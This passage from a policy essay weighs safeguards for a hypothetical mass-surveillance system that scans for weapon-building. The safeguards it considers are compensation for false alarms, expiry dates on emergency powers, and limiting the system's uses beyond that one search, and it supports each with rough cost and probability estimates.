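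A quick appeal to a human expert would reassure people who fear that software will misunderstand them. Compensation would also help. If the authorities repaid $40,000 of the $50,000 that a false alarm costs the chemist, her expected cost would fall from $50 to $10. Paying $100 to each of eight million people who only had to answer a question would cost $800 million a year, a tiny fraction of the price of Bostrom's system. Paying them $50,000 each would cost $400 billion, about a third of that price, which would give officials a strong reason to make the software more accurate. But money would not make an exposed secret private again, and payments larger than the real cost would tempt some people to set off alarms on purpose.

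Expiry dates are the usual protection against emergency powers that last too long, but they conflict with a permanent ban. Europe's legal exception for message scanning lapsed for more than three months in 2026. Child-protection groups could reasonably call that gap harmful, but society survived it. If the monitor were all that prevented thousands of people from making a weapon that could kill billions, even a one-day gap could be catastrophic. Legislators would know this at every renewal, so the vote would probably become a formality.

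One way to reduce the conflict is to let only the added uses expire. The search for the banned weapon would continue indefinitely, but permission to use the system for anything else would end after five years unless legislators renewed it. If each renewal had a 50 per cent chance of passing, each extension to other uses would last ten years on average. The system would then spend 17 per cent of its time in wider use, compared with 80 per cent in the earlier model, where one extension in 200 ended each year. A later legislature could repeal the rule, but if the constitution required a public vote to do so, people would at least know that the monitor was no longer narrow.
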